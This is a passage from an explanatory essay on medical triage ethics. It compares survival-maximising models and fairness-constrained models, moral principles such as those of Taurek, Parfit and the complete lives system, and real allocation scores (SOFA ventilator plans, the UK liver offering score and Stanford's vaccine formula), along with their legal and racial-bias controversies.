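Here *t* is the time at which yellow casualties start to decline faster than red ones, which was 35 minutes in the middle of Mills's five scenarios. Suppose there are 20 reds, 20 yellows and a round trip of 30 minutes. With 30 ambulances, the switch from reds to yellows would come at 25 minutes, but all the reds have left by minute 20, so the order is the same as under START. With ten ambulances, the switch comes at five minutes. With five, the result is below zero, so every yellow goes before any red.

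Mills tested this on 7,500 simulated incidents with 50 casualties each. With five ambulances, the death rate among red and yellow casualties fell by an average of 0.7% to 6.8% compared with START, depending on the scenario. With 15 ambulances, it fell by 1.2% at most and sometimes not at all. *ReSTART*, a later paper by Mills, Argon and colleagues (2014), reports a larger average fall of about 9% across 9,000 simulations, although the death rate rose by up to 2.2% in some incidents. These gains are much smaller than those ThinkSharp reported, and they shrink as more ambulances become available. START's order is reasonable when the last yellow casualty will not have to wait long.

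### Where the survival figures come from

Both methods share the same weakest part, the Sacco survival estimates. Mills built his survival curves by combining these estimates with one physician's judgment of how likely a casualty with each score was to get each START tag.

The starting chances come from a Pennsylvania registry of patients who reached a trauma centre when there was no disaster. The rates of decline come from a panel of 11 trauma experts, who estimated what would happen to people with little or no treatment. Nobody has measured the decline because, as Sigle and colleagues explain, it would be unethical to leave injured people untreated to watch them get worse, so their own model also relies on assumptions about it.

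The panel's table contains some abrupt steps. After an hour, a gunshot casualty who scored 8 still scores 8 and has a 71% chance of survival, while one who scored 7 has dropped to 4 and has a 13% chance. The applied version of the method smooths the table, but it is hard to believe that one point on the scale separates such different outcomes. A single breath can also change the score by a point, since 24 breaths a minute earns four points and 25 earns three. For someone who would otherwise score 8, that miscount lowers the estimated chance of survival by 17 percentage points, more than three times the error that made the dilemma between A and B disappear.

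Mills tested how much errors matter by randomly altering the curves by up to 10% while the model kept using the originals. ReSTART did significantly worse than START in only two of the 7,500 incidents, and in 82 when the changes were up to 20%. This is reassuring about small, scattered errors, but less so about a mistake that all 11 experts might have shared, such as overestimating how long yellow casualties stay stable.

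### Models that include fairness

The Sacco method and ReSTART are both designed only to maximise the number of survivors. Mills notes that triage is contentious because it favours some people over others, but he leaves the ethics outside the scope of his thesis. Newer models often have the same objective. *Optimal Transportation of Casualties to Hospitals after Multi-Disaster Mass Casualty Incidents*, by Kilanitis, Politis and colleagues, presents a model that chooses casualties, hospitals and ambulance routes together to maximise total survivors. It reports up to 59% more survivors than a reds-first rule when injuries are severe and hospitals are near. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Optimization Models Addressing Emergency Management Decisions During a Mass Casualty Incident Response* (2021), also includes equity among its objectives.

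Another way to include fairness is to require a minimum level of service in every area. In *Equity-Aware Ambulance Dispatch after Earthquakes*, Gupta, Saad and colleagues (2026) modelled an earthquake near Memphis with 3,618 casualties in 201 zones and eight working hospitals. When ambulances served the nearest casualties first, 79 zones got almost no service. They then used a linear program that had to serve at least 18% of the casualties in every zone, and the average survival score rose slightly, from 5.03 to 5.09.

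Gupta and colleagues conclude that equity and saving lives are compatible, but their comparison does not quite support this. A minimum only rules out plans, so it can never raise the highest total a linear program can reach. The improvement must come from replacing a crude dispatch rule with an optimised one. Measuring how much the minimum lowers the total, if at all, would require running the same program without it, but they compared theirs only with nearest-first and first-come dispatch. About half the zones also ended up at or near the minimum.

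*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Health Care Resources* (2023) does make the right comparison, between a model that learned to allocate scarce ventilators with a reward for treating four ethnic and racial groups at similar rates and one that learned without it. In simulations, the fairness reward did not reduce the number of lives saved. This resembles the case where A's chance is 0.55, in which the fairer option does not lower the expected number of survivors. This result may not hold for other hospitals or other definitions of fairness, and equal rates between groups would not help the worst-placed person within a group.

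Setting a minimum chance of survival also involves the same judgment as setting a weight. If every casualty must have at least a 0.45 chance, the team has to treat A first. If 0.20 is enough, a program that maximises survivors will send the team to B.

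## Competing principles for who is saved first

The team choosing between A and B knew only their chances of survival. Hospital staff usually know more about their patients, including how old they are, how long they might live afterwards and who arrived first. Any of these facts could change the order. Suppose three patients need a ventilator and the hospital has one to spare:

| Patient | Age | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Chance without it | Years left after surviving |
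|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72 | 80% | 20% | 12 |
| Ben | 35 | 70% | 25% | 45 |
| Cleo | 58 | 35% | 5% | 25 |

The ventilator adds 60 percentage points to Ana's chance of survival, 45 to Ben's and 30 to Cleo's, so a hospital that wants the most survivors will give it to Ana. Multiplying each patient's gain by the years that patient would have left gives 7.2 expected years for Ana, 20.3 for Ben and 7.5 for Cleo, so a hospital that wants the most years of life will choose Ben. Cleo is the most likely to die without help, so a hospital that treats the sickest first will choose her.

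| Principle | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| Save the most life-years | Ben | Cleo | Ana |
| Treat the sickest first | Cleo | Ana | Ben |

### Lives, years and the worst off

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) sorts eight principles into four groups: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness.

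Two of the eight principles maximise benefit. One is to save the most lives. It is attractive because nobody has to judge whose life is worth more. But suppose a hospital can save either one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, or three 70-year-olds, who would live another ten years each. The principle favours the three, and Persad and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is right.

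Saving the most life-years means choosing whatever adds the most years in total, which here favours the 20-year-old, by 60 years to 30. If living longer is good, more years should be better than fewer. But under this principle, an extra year counts the same for someone who has already had 80 as for someone who would otherwise die at 20. Some versions also adjust the years for quality. One British measure counts ten years with moderately impaired mobility as 8.5 healthy years, although someone used to a wheelchair may value her years as much as anyone else.

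One way to help the worst off is to treat the sickest first, because they are in the most danger now. The best argument for this is that a person about to die cannot wait, while healthier people may recover unaided or get help later. That makes sense in an emergency department, where the shortage is brief. It works less well for donated livers, which are always scarce. A patient whose liver is failing slowly may lose out to a sicker patient today and find no liver available when her turn comes.

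If the worst off are those who have had the least life, the youngest are saved first. Someone who dies at 20 has missed most of what a 70-year-old has already had. People planning their own lives might also choose to reserve scarce treatment for their early years, to improve their chances of reaching old age. But a strict youngest-first rule would save a two-month-old before a 20-year-old, and most people think the 20-year-old's death is worse.

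### Arrival, usefulness, merit and loyalty

First come, first served gives the ventilator to whoever arrives first. Supporters call this a natural lottery, and it spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to a newcomer. But of two equally sick people, the one with a car and no children to look after will often arrive first. Persad and colleagues therefore reject the principle while accepting real lotteries.

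Another principle gives priority to people who will save others, such as vaccine workers in a pandemic. The aim is to save the people who need the vaccine, so a planner can defend this priority without claiming that a vaccine worker's life is worth more. Deciding who qualifies is difficult. Funeral directors may be essential in an influenza pandemic, but saving them does not relieve a shortage of intensive care beds. A nurse who needs a ventilator may recover too late to help anyone. Hawryluck (2010), in *Ethics of Triage*, found that planners who wanted to favour key workers had mostly not settled how many of each kind to save or who would decide.

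Weighing merit or blame means ranking patients by what they have done. The strongest example in its favour is a patient who donated a kidney and now needs one. A dialysis committee in Seattle in the 1960s, which favoured parents and churchgoers, is the best-known example against it. Schuster (2023), in *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, imagines two ventilators and five patients, including a young man who refused vaccination and ignored travel warnings, and a doctor who caught the virus from her patients. Many people would feel the doctor deserves a ventilator more than the young man does. But a triage officer has no time to find out why he refused the vaccine, and if recklessness counts, she should also ask the other patients about their driving and drinking.

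Favouring one's own side means putting friends, fellow citizens or comrades first. People have special duties to some others, and few would blame a father for rescuing his own child before a stranger's. An army may also owe its soldiers care in return for the risks they take. The principle is harder to defend when the rescuer controls a public resource. A coastguard captain who rescued a few friends before a larger group of strangers would wrong people with an equal claim to the ship. In war, the First Geneva Convention forbids medics to favour their own side.

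### Taurek's case against counting

The coastguard example comes from the philosopher John Taurek, who went much further. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he denied that rescuers have a general duty to save five people rather than one. He imagined having a drug that six people need to survive. David needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek thought he could permissibly save either David or the five.

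He gave three arguments, which Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, sets out as premises. In simplified form, the argument from friendship is:

1. If rescuers had a duty to save the five, merely liking David could not cancel it.
2. A rescuer who knows and likes David may give him the drug.
3. So rescuers have no duty to save the five.

Derek Parfit published the best-known reply, *Innumerate Ethics*, a year later (Parfit, 1978). He asked how close the rescuer and David are. If David is only an acquaintance, most people would deny that the rescuer may let five others die to save him. If the rescuer loves David, his death would be a terrible loss to the rescuer, who can have a duty to save strangers without being required to make so large a sacrifice.

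Taurek also argued from what David could do for himself:

1. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it and save himself.
2. Whatever David may do for himself, someone else may do for him.
3. So a stranger may give David the drug.

Parfit rejected the step from David to the stranger. He argued that people may give their own survival extra weight, but that this permission does not pass to others. If it did, a bystander could save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life, because the arm's owner might be allowed to make that choice. Taurek accepted this consequence, but Parfit expected that few others would.

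The third argument is about whether losses add up:

1. Special obligations aside, rescuers could have a duty to save the five only if five deaths were a worse outcome than one.
2. Each death is a loss to the person who dies, and nobody suffers all five losses.
3. So five deaths are not a worse outcome than one, and rescuers have no duty to save the five.

Taurek accepted that it makes sense to save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, but he thought people were different because what matters is how much each person stands to lose. Parfit replied that fifty headaches can be worse for one person than a migraine, even though no single headache is as bad. He argued that fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total as one person with fifty. On his view, giving everyone equal weight means that numbers matter: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

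This reply is a strong argument against the claim that suffering cannot be added, but a weaker one for requiring a rescuer to choose the larger total. Someone like David could still refuse to accept that total as a reason for letting him die.

### Balancing one person against another

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger group without adding up losses. Suppose a rescuer can save either Alan, or both Bob and Christine. The reason to save Alan balances the reason to save Bob. Scanlon and Kamm (2005, *Aggregation and two moral methods*) hold that Christine then breaks the tie. They argue that a rescuer who still felt free to save either side would be treating Christine as if Christine were not there.

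Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, objects that Christine's presence does make a difference on Taurek's view. The rescuer may save her, and must do so if saving Bob. Kamm and Scanlon need her presence to make a particular kind of difference, which is to create a duty to save her group, and Taurek denies that it does.

In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) similarly argues, using voting rules, that equality alone cannot settle whether numbers should count. Under majority rule, one extra vote breaks a tie. Under a unanimity rule, an extra vote may change nothing, yet all voters have equal power because each has a veto. Counting numbers resembles majority rule, Taurek's view resembles unanimity, and both treat people as equals.

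Taurek's position can still allow a public service to save the larger group. He accepted that citizens who share a rescue ship could agree beforehand to this policy, because none of them knows which group they will be in and it gives each of them the best chance of being saved. The same reasoning would support this policy for most ambulance services.

The argument that everyone would agree in advance to save the larger group fails when people know that they will be in the minority. Taurek imagined an island where most people live in the north. A policy of saving the larger group would give southerners a lower chance of rescue for the same contribution, so they could reasonably refuse it. Parfit answered that the majority should pay the minority's share, but money does not help a southerner who is left on the island. Someone whose disability means she would need a ventilator twice as long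 as others is in a similar position, because she can foresee that a policy of saving the most people will rank her low.

### Coins and weighted lotteries

Taurek said he would flip a coin to decide whether to save David or the five. This gives all six people an equal chance of being saved, which he thought best expressed equal concern for them. He would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five. Doggett points out that Taurek never said everyone must flip a coin.

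A weighted lottery gives larger groups better odds. The rescuer could put all six names in a hat and draw one. If the name is David's, he gets the drug, and if it is anyone else's, the other five all get it.

| Procedure | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.0 |
| Draw a name | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.3 |
| Save the larger group | 0 | 1 | 5.0 |

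The case for flipping a coin depends on the assumptions that people are owed equal chances and that adding someone to one side should not change those chances. Supporters of the weighted lottery reject the second assumption, since each person added to a side improves its odds. They still assume that David is owed some chance, even if giving him one means more people die. People who would save the five think the rescuer treats David fairly by giving his life the same weight as each of the others. Scanlon therefore saw no reason to hold a lottery.

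Parfit thought there was some reason to flip a coin even when the groups are unequal, but not enough to justify doing so. It is bad luck for David that the other group is larger, but a coin flip would only shift the bad luck to someone else. Sanders's *Why the Numbers Should Sometimes Count* describes an extreme case in which a rescuer can save either one person in a capsule or the ten billion people on a planet. Flipping a fair coin would leave the planet with a 50% chance of being destroyed.

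Lotteries are much easier to defend when patients stand to benefit almost equally. They are quick, hard to corrupt, and need little information. They also prevent a small and perhaps mistaken difference in estimated survival from deciding who lives. But few people would draw lots between a patient who could gain 40 years and one who could gain four months, so someone has to decide how small the difference must be to use a lottery.

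### The complete lives system

Persad and colleagues concluded that no single principle is enough. They called a principle insufficient if it leaves out something relevant, but held that it can still be part of a larger system. They excluded any principle that lets in something irrelevant, which they called flawed. They rejected first come, first served as flawed because it rewards wealth and connections. They also rejected sickest first because they considered how ill someone is now to be arbitrary when the shortage is lasting.

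The proposed complete lives system combines five principles: favour the young, consider prognosis, save the most lives, draw lots between roughly equal patients and, in public health emergencies only, favour people who will save others. The aim is for as many people as possible to live through every stage of life. People aged roughly 15 to 40 get the best chance of treatment, and the chance falls for progressively younger and older patients.

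One objection is that this discriminates against older people. Persad and colleagues reply that everyone who is 65 was once 25, so a rule based on age treats people equally over their whole lives, unlike a rule based on race or sex. This argument works best if the rule lasts for generations. A 65-year-old in the first pandemic after a hospital adopts the rule gets low priority without having benefited from it when she was young.

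Critics have also objected that the system is unfair to children. Persad and colleagues rank adolescents above infants because adolescents have received care and education from others and have plans that need a full life to carry out. Yet they would give a poor adolescent the same priority as a rich one who has received more investment. They explain that priority depends on the investment people are entitled to by a certain age, but this may not justify ranking an infant lower because she has not yet received hers.

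For a triage officer, the biggest problem is that the system offers too little guidance. It would probably favour Ben, who is young and has a good prognosis, but the principle of saving the most lives favours Ana, and the system has no weights for settling the conflict. Persad and colleagues themselves call it a framework rather than an algorithm. *Standing By Our Principles* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2010), a later reply to the critics Kerstein and Bognar, lists three main disagreements: whether to treat the sickest first, whether quality of life counts, and why adolescents should come before infants.

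### Principles that the law has restricted

According to Hawryluck, early pandemic plans excluded patients from intensive care for permanent cognitive impairment, among other reasons. In March 2020, US disability groups complained about such plans to the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights. An Alabama plan, for example, which the state withdrew that April, had described people with severe intellectual disabilities as possibly poor candidates for ventilators. In August 2020, Utah resolved another complaint by removing long-term life expectancy from its criteria, which ruled out ranking patients by life-years.

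These agreements were with individual states. A federal regulation that took effect in July 2024 bars health providers that receive the department's funding from denying treatment because they consider a disabled person's life less valuable. It also restricts measures that give less value to extra years of life because of a disability.

In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in December 2021 that lawmakers had to protect disabled people from discrimination in pandemic triage. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025) describes the law that followed a year later, section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival. They could not consider disability, age or frailty, and they could not take a ventilator from one patient to give to another. The complete lives system would have broken this law because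 it ranks patients by age. Section 5c covered only shortages caused at least partly by infectious disease, so it did not apply to shortages caused solely by an earthquake or a bombing.

Schuster saw a difficulty in using short-term chance of survival as the only permitted criterion. Age and frailty can lower that chance, so they could still affect who is saved first even if they are banned as reasons in themselves.

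Fourteen doctors, backed by a doctors' union, challenged section 5c. In a decision published in November 2025, the court declared it void from the beginning because it restricted doctors' freedom to practise and the federal parliament had no power to make such a rule. The court did not decide whether the criteria themselves were acceptable. Lawmakers still have the duty the court established in 2021, but it now falls mainly to the 16 states. Berlin's state government told the state parliament that it would work with the other states on a common rule.

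In April 2026, disability organisations were still urging the states to act. In their *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, they asked for most of section 5c back, along with a stricter limit. They argued that if several patients have a real chance of surviving intensive care, doctors should not compare the size of those chances. A hospital could then no longer prefer Ana to Cleo because Ana's chance is 80% and Cleo's is 35%. This would protect patients whose disabilities lower their chances, but it would probably save fewer lives, and doctors would still need another way to choose.

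### From a list of principles to an order

Ethicists broadly agree on some points. Persad and colleagues do not treat ability to pay as a plausible way to allocate life-saving care. Most ethicists think rescuers should save the larger group when everything else is equal. Even Taurek, as Muñoz reads him, thought it wrong to save Bob alone when the rescuer could just as easily save Christine too, so he and those who favor saving the larger group both reject that option. People still disagree about how much age, remaining years, urgency and past conduct should count, and about whether giving someone a chance is worth losing lives.

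A hospital committee could agree on which principles matter and still be unable to rank patients. Suppose it gives equal weight to the three principles in the table above. Ana comes before Ben under two of them, Ben before Cleo under two, and Cleo before Ana under two, so whichever patient is placed first, another patient comes before them under most of the principles. This pattern is known as Condorcet's paradox, after the French mathematician who studied it in voting. Adding up each patient's three ranks does not help either, because every total is six.

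The committee could break the tie by giving one principle slightly more weight. Ana would get the ventilator if the extra weight went to lives, Ben if it went to life-years, and Cleo if it went to urgency.

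## Allocation scores in use and the choices they hid

A committee that can't agree how to rank Ana, Ben and Cleo can still produce a ranking by giving points for each consideration and adding them up. Health services have used formulas like this to plan for ventilator shortages, offer donated livers and hand out vaccines. In each case the formula contained a judgment about whose need counts for more, and few people noticed it until they saw who ranked lowest.

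### Ventilators and the SOFA score

When US hospitals planned for a ventilator shortage in 2020, most chose a score intensive care doctors already knew, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies used it. Staff rate six organ systems from 0 to 4, using measurements such as blood pressure and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A higher total, up to 24, means worse organ failure. The specialists who devised SOFA in the 1990s had warned that it was "designed not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications".

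The plans gave priority to patients with low scores but used different cutoffs. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, compared three plans that other states and hospitals widely copied. A patient with a score of 8 would be in the top priority group under Maryland's plan but in the second under New York's and Pennsylvania's.

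Massachusetts published a more elaborate formula on 7 April 2020:

1. Give 1 point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 points for 6 to 9, 3 points for 10 to 12, and 4 points for anything higher.
2. Add 2 points for a major illness that substantially affects long-term survival, or 4 points for a condition likely to kill within a year.
3. Treat patients with a total of 1 or 2 first, then those with 3 to 5, then those with 6 to 8.

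The first step is meant to save lives and the second to save life-years, so the points determine how much weight each goal gets. A previously healthy patient with a SOFA score of 13 gets 4 points, as does a patient with a SOFA score of 6 and a major chronic illness. Whoever wrote the formula decided that these two patients have an equal claim to a ventilator, although the table of points looks purely medical.

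SOFA also predicted deaths from Covid-19 poorly. Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reports a study by Raschke and colleagues of 675 patients who needed ventilators. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, SOFA scored 0.59 and age alone scored 0.66. Sherak and colleagues also found that age predicted deaths better, scoring 0.80 to SOFA's 0.68 among 2,648 patients admitted with Covid-19. Among 75,601 intensive care patients from before the pandemic, however, SOFA scored 0.74 and age scored 0.63. The planners had applied a score that was reasonable for general intensive care to a new disease before anyone could check whether it worked there.

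Many states had meanwhile removed age from their plans. In 2020 the federal Office for Civil Rights warned hospitals not to deny care because of stereotypes or judgments about a person's worth based on age or disability. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested how leaving age out affects predictions of death. They studied 7,660 critically ill adults at 22 hospitals and chose the sample so that 90% of admissions had Covid-19. In the ten hospitals they used to check their model, SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. It predicted 14% for patients over 80, and 31% died.

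Hermsen and colleagues propose a score of 0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA, in which each decade of life counts for 2.6 SOFA points. New York's plan would put an 80-year-old with a SOFA score of 6 in the top group and a 30-year-old with a score of 8 in the second. The new score gives the 80-year-old 22.1 and the 30-year-old 11.1, so the 30-year-old goes first. One of the researchers, Govind Persad, also helped to design the complete lives system, which favours younger adults on moral grounds. The argument for the new score concerns only who is likely to survive, so someone who rejects the complete lives system could still accept it. Even with age included, the score reached only 0.62 in those ten hospitals, compared with 0.54 for SOFA alone, so it would still put many pairs of patients in the wrong order.

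### Errors that differ by race

Miller and colleagues looked for racial differences in the records of 95,549 Black and White patients admitted to intensive care in 2014 and 2015. Among patients whom Pennsylvania's cutoffs would have put in the top priority group, 2.7% of Black patients' stays and 3.8% of White patients' stays ended in death. SOFA therefore overestimated Black patients' risk of death, which would have lowered their priority. The kidney rating contributed to the error because creatinine tends to be higher in Black patients than in White patients with equal kidney function. Hermsen and colleagues add that Black patients have more chronic kidney disease, which SOFA scores much like sudden kidney failure.

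Miller and colleagues had to raise the cutoffs for Black patients by two points to equalise the death rates. From this they estimated that, if only the top group could have intensive care, Pennsylvania's plan would wrongly exclude Black patients in 15.6% of their stays. The figure for Maryland's plan, which had a more generous cutoff, was 6.5%. The same flaw in the score therefore does more than twice as much harm under Pennsylvania's plan as under Maryland's.

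These patients did not have Covid-19, and the evidence from the pandemic is mixed. Sherak and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and White Covid-19 patients in how well SOFA predicted death. Hermsen and colleagues found a modest difference. In the ten hospitals, SOFA predicted that 13.6% of Black patients' episodes on life support would end in death, but only 12.0% did. Adding age lowered the prediction only to 13.4%.

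A score can also be equally accurate for two groups and still give one of them lower priority. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) covers 498 patients whom six Boston-area hospitals scored under the Massachusetts formula in case ventilators ran out. The score predicted deaths about as well for Black patients (0.76) as for White patients (0.78). Yet 15.2% of Black patients fell into the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of everyone else, though these percentages represent only 12 and 34 people. If discrimination had already damaged some patients' health, a score that perfectly predicted their survival would still give them lower priority for a ventilator because of that damage.

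The Boston hospitals found enough ventilators and never used the ranking. Researchers later discovered the problems by running the formulas on patient records. Massachusetts revised its guidelines within two weeks because advocates objected to the points for chronic illness, but it kept SOFA. In 2025 Hermsen and colleagues still described SOFA as the cornerstone of most US plans.

### Livers and the five-year limit

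Britain has used the Transplant Benefit Score to offer livers since March 2018. Before then, a donor's liver went to the local transplant centre, which gave it to the sickest compatible patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, now offers most livers from donors declared brain-stem dead to a named patient anywhere in the country. The score came from a working group within its Liver Advisory Group that examined the options for a national scheme. It uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age and diagnosis, and seven about the donor.

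Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe two statistical models, one of survival on the waiting list and one of survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between the two predictions:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

This is a ranking by benefit rather than urgency, like the Sacco method's. But both predictions stop at five years, because the designers lacked longer follow-up data when they built the models. Suppose a 65-year-old and a 35-year-old both need the same liver:

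| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 | 1 | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| Aged 35 | 3 | 40 | 37 | 2 |

The 65-year-old gets the liver, even though the 35-year-old would gain far more life. The score does not count the 35 years that the younger patient would live after the limit.

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations told the NHS that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. They cited modelling based on patients at the Scottish transplant unit. Patients aged 60 or over had a median predicted survival of 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For patients aged 25 to 49, the figures were 861 and 1,573 days. With a transplant, both groups are close to the limit of 1,826 days, so the younger patients can hardly show a larger gain. Some older patients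 whose disease was too mild for the waiting list scored higher than younger patients who were urgently ill.

The limit explains only part of this. The model also predicts that older patients die sooner while they wait, which would be a good reason to treat them first if true. The researchers doubted this prediction because standard measures of liver disease were about equal in the two age groups and the waiting-list data may be biased.

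The score also leaves out patients' quality of life while they wait. One person who had a transplant at 39, after waiting more than three years, told the charities, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Being ill in this way adds little to a patient's score if they are unlikely to die soon.

The NHS has mainly answered that the scheme works. Allen and colleagues found that fewer people died on the waiting list in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. The longer record is less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, before the change 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, and since then the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering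 Scheme* also promises more life-years from each liver, but neither waiting-list deaths nor one-year survival measures this.

The NHS has also adjusted the score. It updated the underlying estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it removed the weight for being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer. It made another change after monitoring showed an unintended effect on people with liver cancer, and then set up a formal review. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft from September 2025, describes larger changes: a simpler score based on need, no use of age as an unadjusted factor, a right of appeal, and a tool for calculating scores.

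In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead implementation. Rowe had co-authored the modelling that the charities cited. A score based on need would partly restore the older principle of treating the sickest first, so the reform changes the aim of the scheme as well as how it calculates scores.

### Stanford's vaccine list

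Stanford Medicine, a hospital group in California, received its first 5,000 doses of a Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020. A committee created a formula to decide which staff would get them. STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020) calls it "a rules-based formula", so it used simple arithmetic and had not learned from data. Employees could score between 0 and 3.48. According to Government Technology, they earned points for being 65 or older or 25 or younger, for meeting state health guidelines, and for the rate of Covid-19 in their job and department.

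Stanford's list for its first 5,000 vaccines included seven of about 1,300 residents, who are junior doctors in specialist training. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that in the same week the hospital asked residents to volunteer for intensive care because it expected more Covid-19 patients. In an email quoted in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020), a chief resident explained that residents had no assigned location, such as a nursing unit, so they got zero points for the risk there. They also lost points for being young, but most were too old for the 25-or-younger group.

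The residents protested on Friday 18 December. A hospital representative told them, "There's problems with our algorithm," and a protester shouted back, "Algorithms suck!" (BigDATAwire, 2020). A neurology resident told NPR (2020) that a flawed algorithm was no excuse. The sequence of events supports her, since people had chosen the inputs and decided how to score a blank location. According to *Why would we second guess the algorithm*, a post on SorryWatch, a blog about public apologies, administrators knew of the mistake by the Tuesday before the protest. When the residents contacted the vaccine task force, it reportedly did not change the list.

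Stanford then apologised and took "complete responsibility" for the errors, according to The Verge's *Stanford algorithm decided to vaccinate only seven of its frontline COVID-19 workers* (2020). Stanford also dropped the formula and gave more doses to residents who worked with patients.

### Stand-ins, blanks and time limits

Stanford wanted to protect the staff most exposed to the virus, and used infection rates in their assigned workplaces as a stand-in for exposure. The ventilator plans used present organ failure as a stand-in for future survival. Some stand-in is unavoidable because future deaths can't be measured in advance, but it causes problems when it works less well for some people than for others. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who commented on the Stanford list in Government Technology, had found a larger example in software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their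 future medical costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. He and his colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Designers also have to decide how to score missing data. In the SOFA studies by Miller and Hermsen, a missing test result counted as zero, the value for a healthy organ, so a patient whose tests had not come back would move up the queue. At Stanford a missing location also counted as zero, but there zero meant no exposure, so residents moved down. Whether filling blanks with zero helps or harms people depends on which end of the scale gets priority, though it looks like a technical convention in both cases.

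A time limit can change the order of the three patients who need a ventilator. When every year counted, Ben came first with 20.3 expected years to Ana's 7.2. If only the first five years count, Ana gets 3.0 and Ben 2.3, because the ventilator adds more to her chance of survival. Ben overtakes her only when the limit is longer than 16 years. With a short limit, a rule meant to save the most life-years gives the same order as a rule that saves the most lives. A designer who picks five years because the data end there may not mean to take a side in the dispute over age, but the choice still determines who gets the ventilator.

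### Whether judgment without a formula is better

Defenders of scoring can reply that doctors also use weights when they decide case by case, and that nobody can inspect those weights. The Iranian nurse who unintentionally paid more attention to children had no formula that anyone could check. Massachusetts provides a small test of whether doctors' judgment is fairer. Its revised guidelines replaced the assessment of chronic illnesses with a doctor's estimate of whether the patient would otherwise survive one year or five. Under the first version, 8.6% of Black patients and 8.2% of others got the worst mark for long-term survival. Under the doctors' estimates, those shares rose to 20.4% and 15.2%. The 20.4% represents only nine Black patients, so the figures can't establish that the doctors were biased, but they don't suggest that judgment made the ranking fairer.

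Abandoning a flawed score can also lead to more deaths. Riviello and colleagues simulated a shortage of 30 ventilators among 244 patients, assuming that anyone who went without one would die. Using the Massachusetts score led to eight additional deaths, compared with 23 under a lottery. When the shortage was 140 ventilators, the difference was smaller, with 76 additional deaths under the score and 88 under the lottery, and could have been due to chance. The lottery did not consistently help any racial group.

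The best argument for formulas is that other people can test them. Miller and colleagues could apply three states' plans to thousands of old records and count who would have lost out. Nobody can do that with a doctor's bedside judgment. But publishing the weights is not enough. Anyone could read the ventilator plans' cutoffs, but researchers found the racial error only when they compared the scores with actual deaths. Patients waiting for a liver had less information, and the charities complained that even the weight of each factor was unclear. At Stanford, the press obtained the formula after the list had caused a protest.

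Correction also depends on someone having the authority and time to make it. Stanford replaced its list within days because 1,300 doctors noticed the problem together and could protest outside the building. People waiting for a liver are scattered and ill, and PSC Support objects that the NHS has not made some agreed changes to the liver scheme after more than five years. A formula can also change by accident. In September 2019, an untested change to the liver software affected how many patients appeared as candidates for a named offer, and the NHS removed it eight days later.

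A national score also repeats the same mistake for every patient it ranks, while doctors at different hospitals at least make different mistakes. The liver scheme still leaves some decisions to transplant centres, which choose who gets the liver when a donor is declared dead after their heart stops. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members, because doctors can use them to help patients whom the score has kept waiting. It wants centres to keep that choice until the new scheme has been shown to be fair.

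## Machines built to make the moral choice

The committees behind the ventilator and liver formulas set the weights themselves. Researchers have also tried to infer weights from people's decisions, using cases that ethicists agree on, the public's choices, or the habits of a single medic. A system built in any of these ways can choose between patients without anyone's input.

### Rules learned from ethicists

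Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, start from the view that doctors have several duties, none of which always overrides the others. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, because each is binding unless it conflicts with a weightier one. Knowing the duties isn't enough to tell which is weightier in a given case, so the Andersons wanted a program to learn this from ethicists' verdicts.

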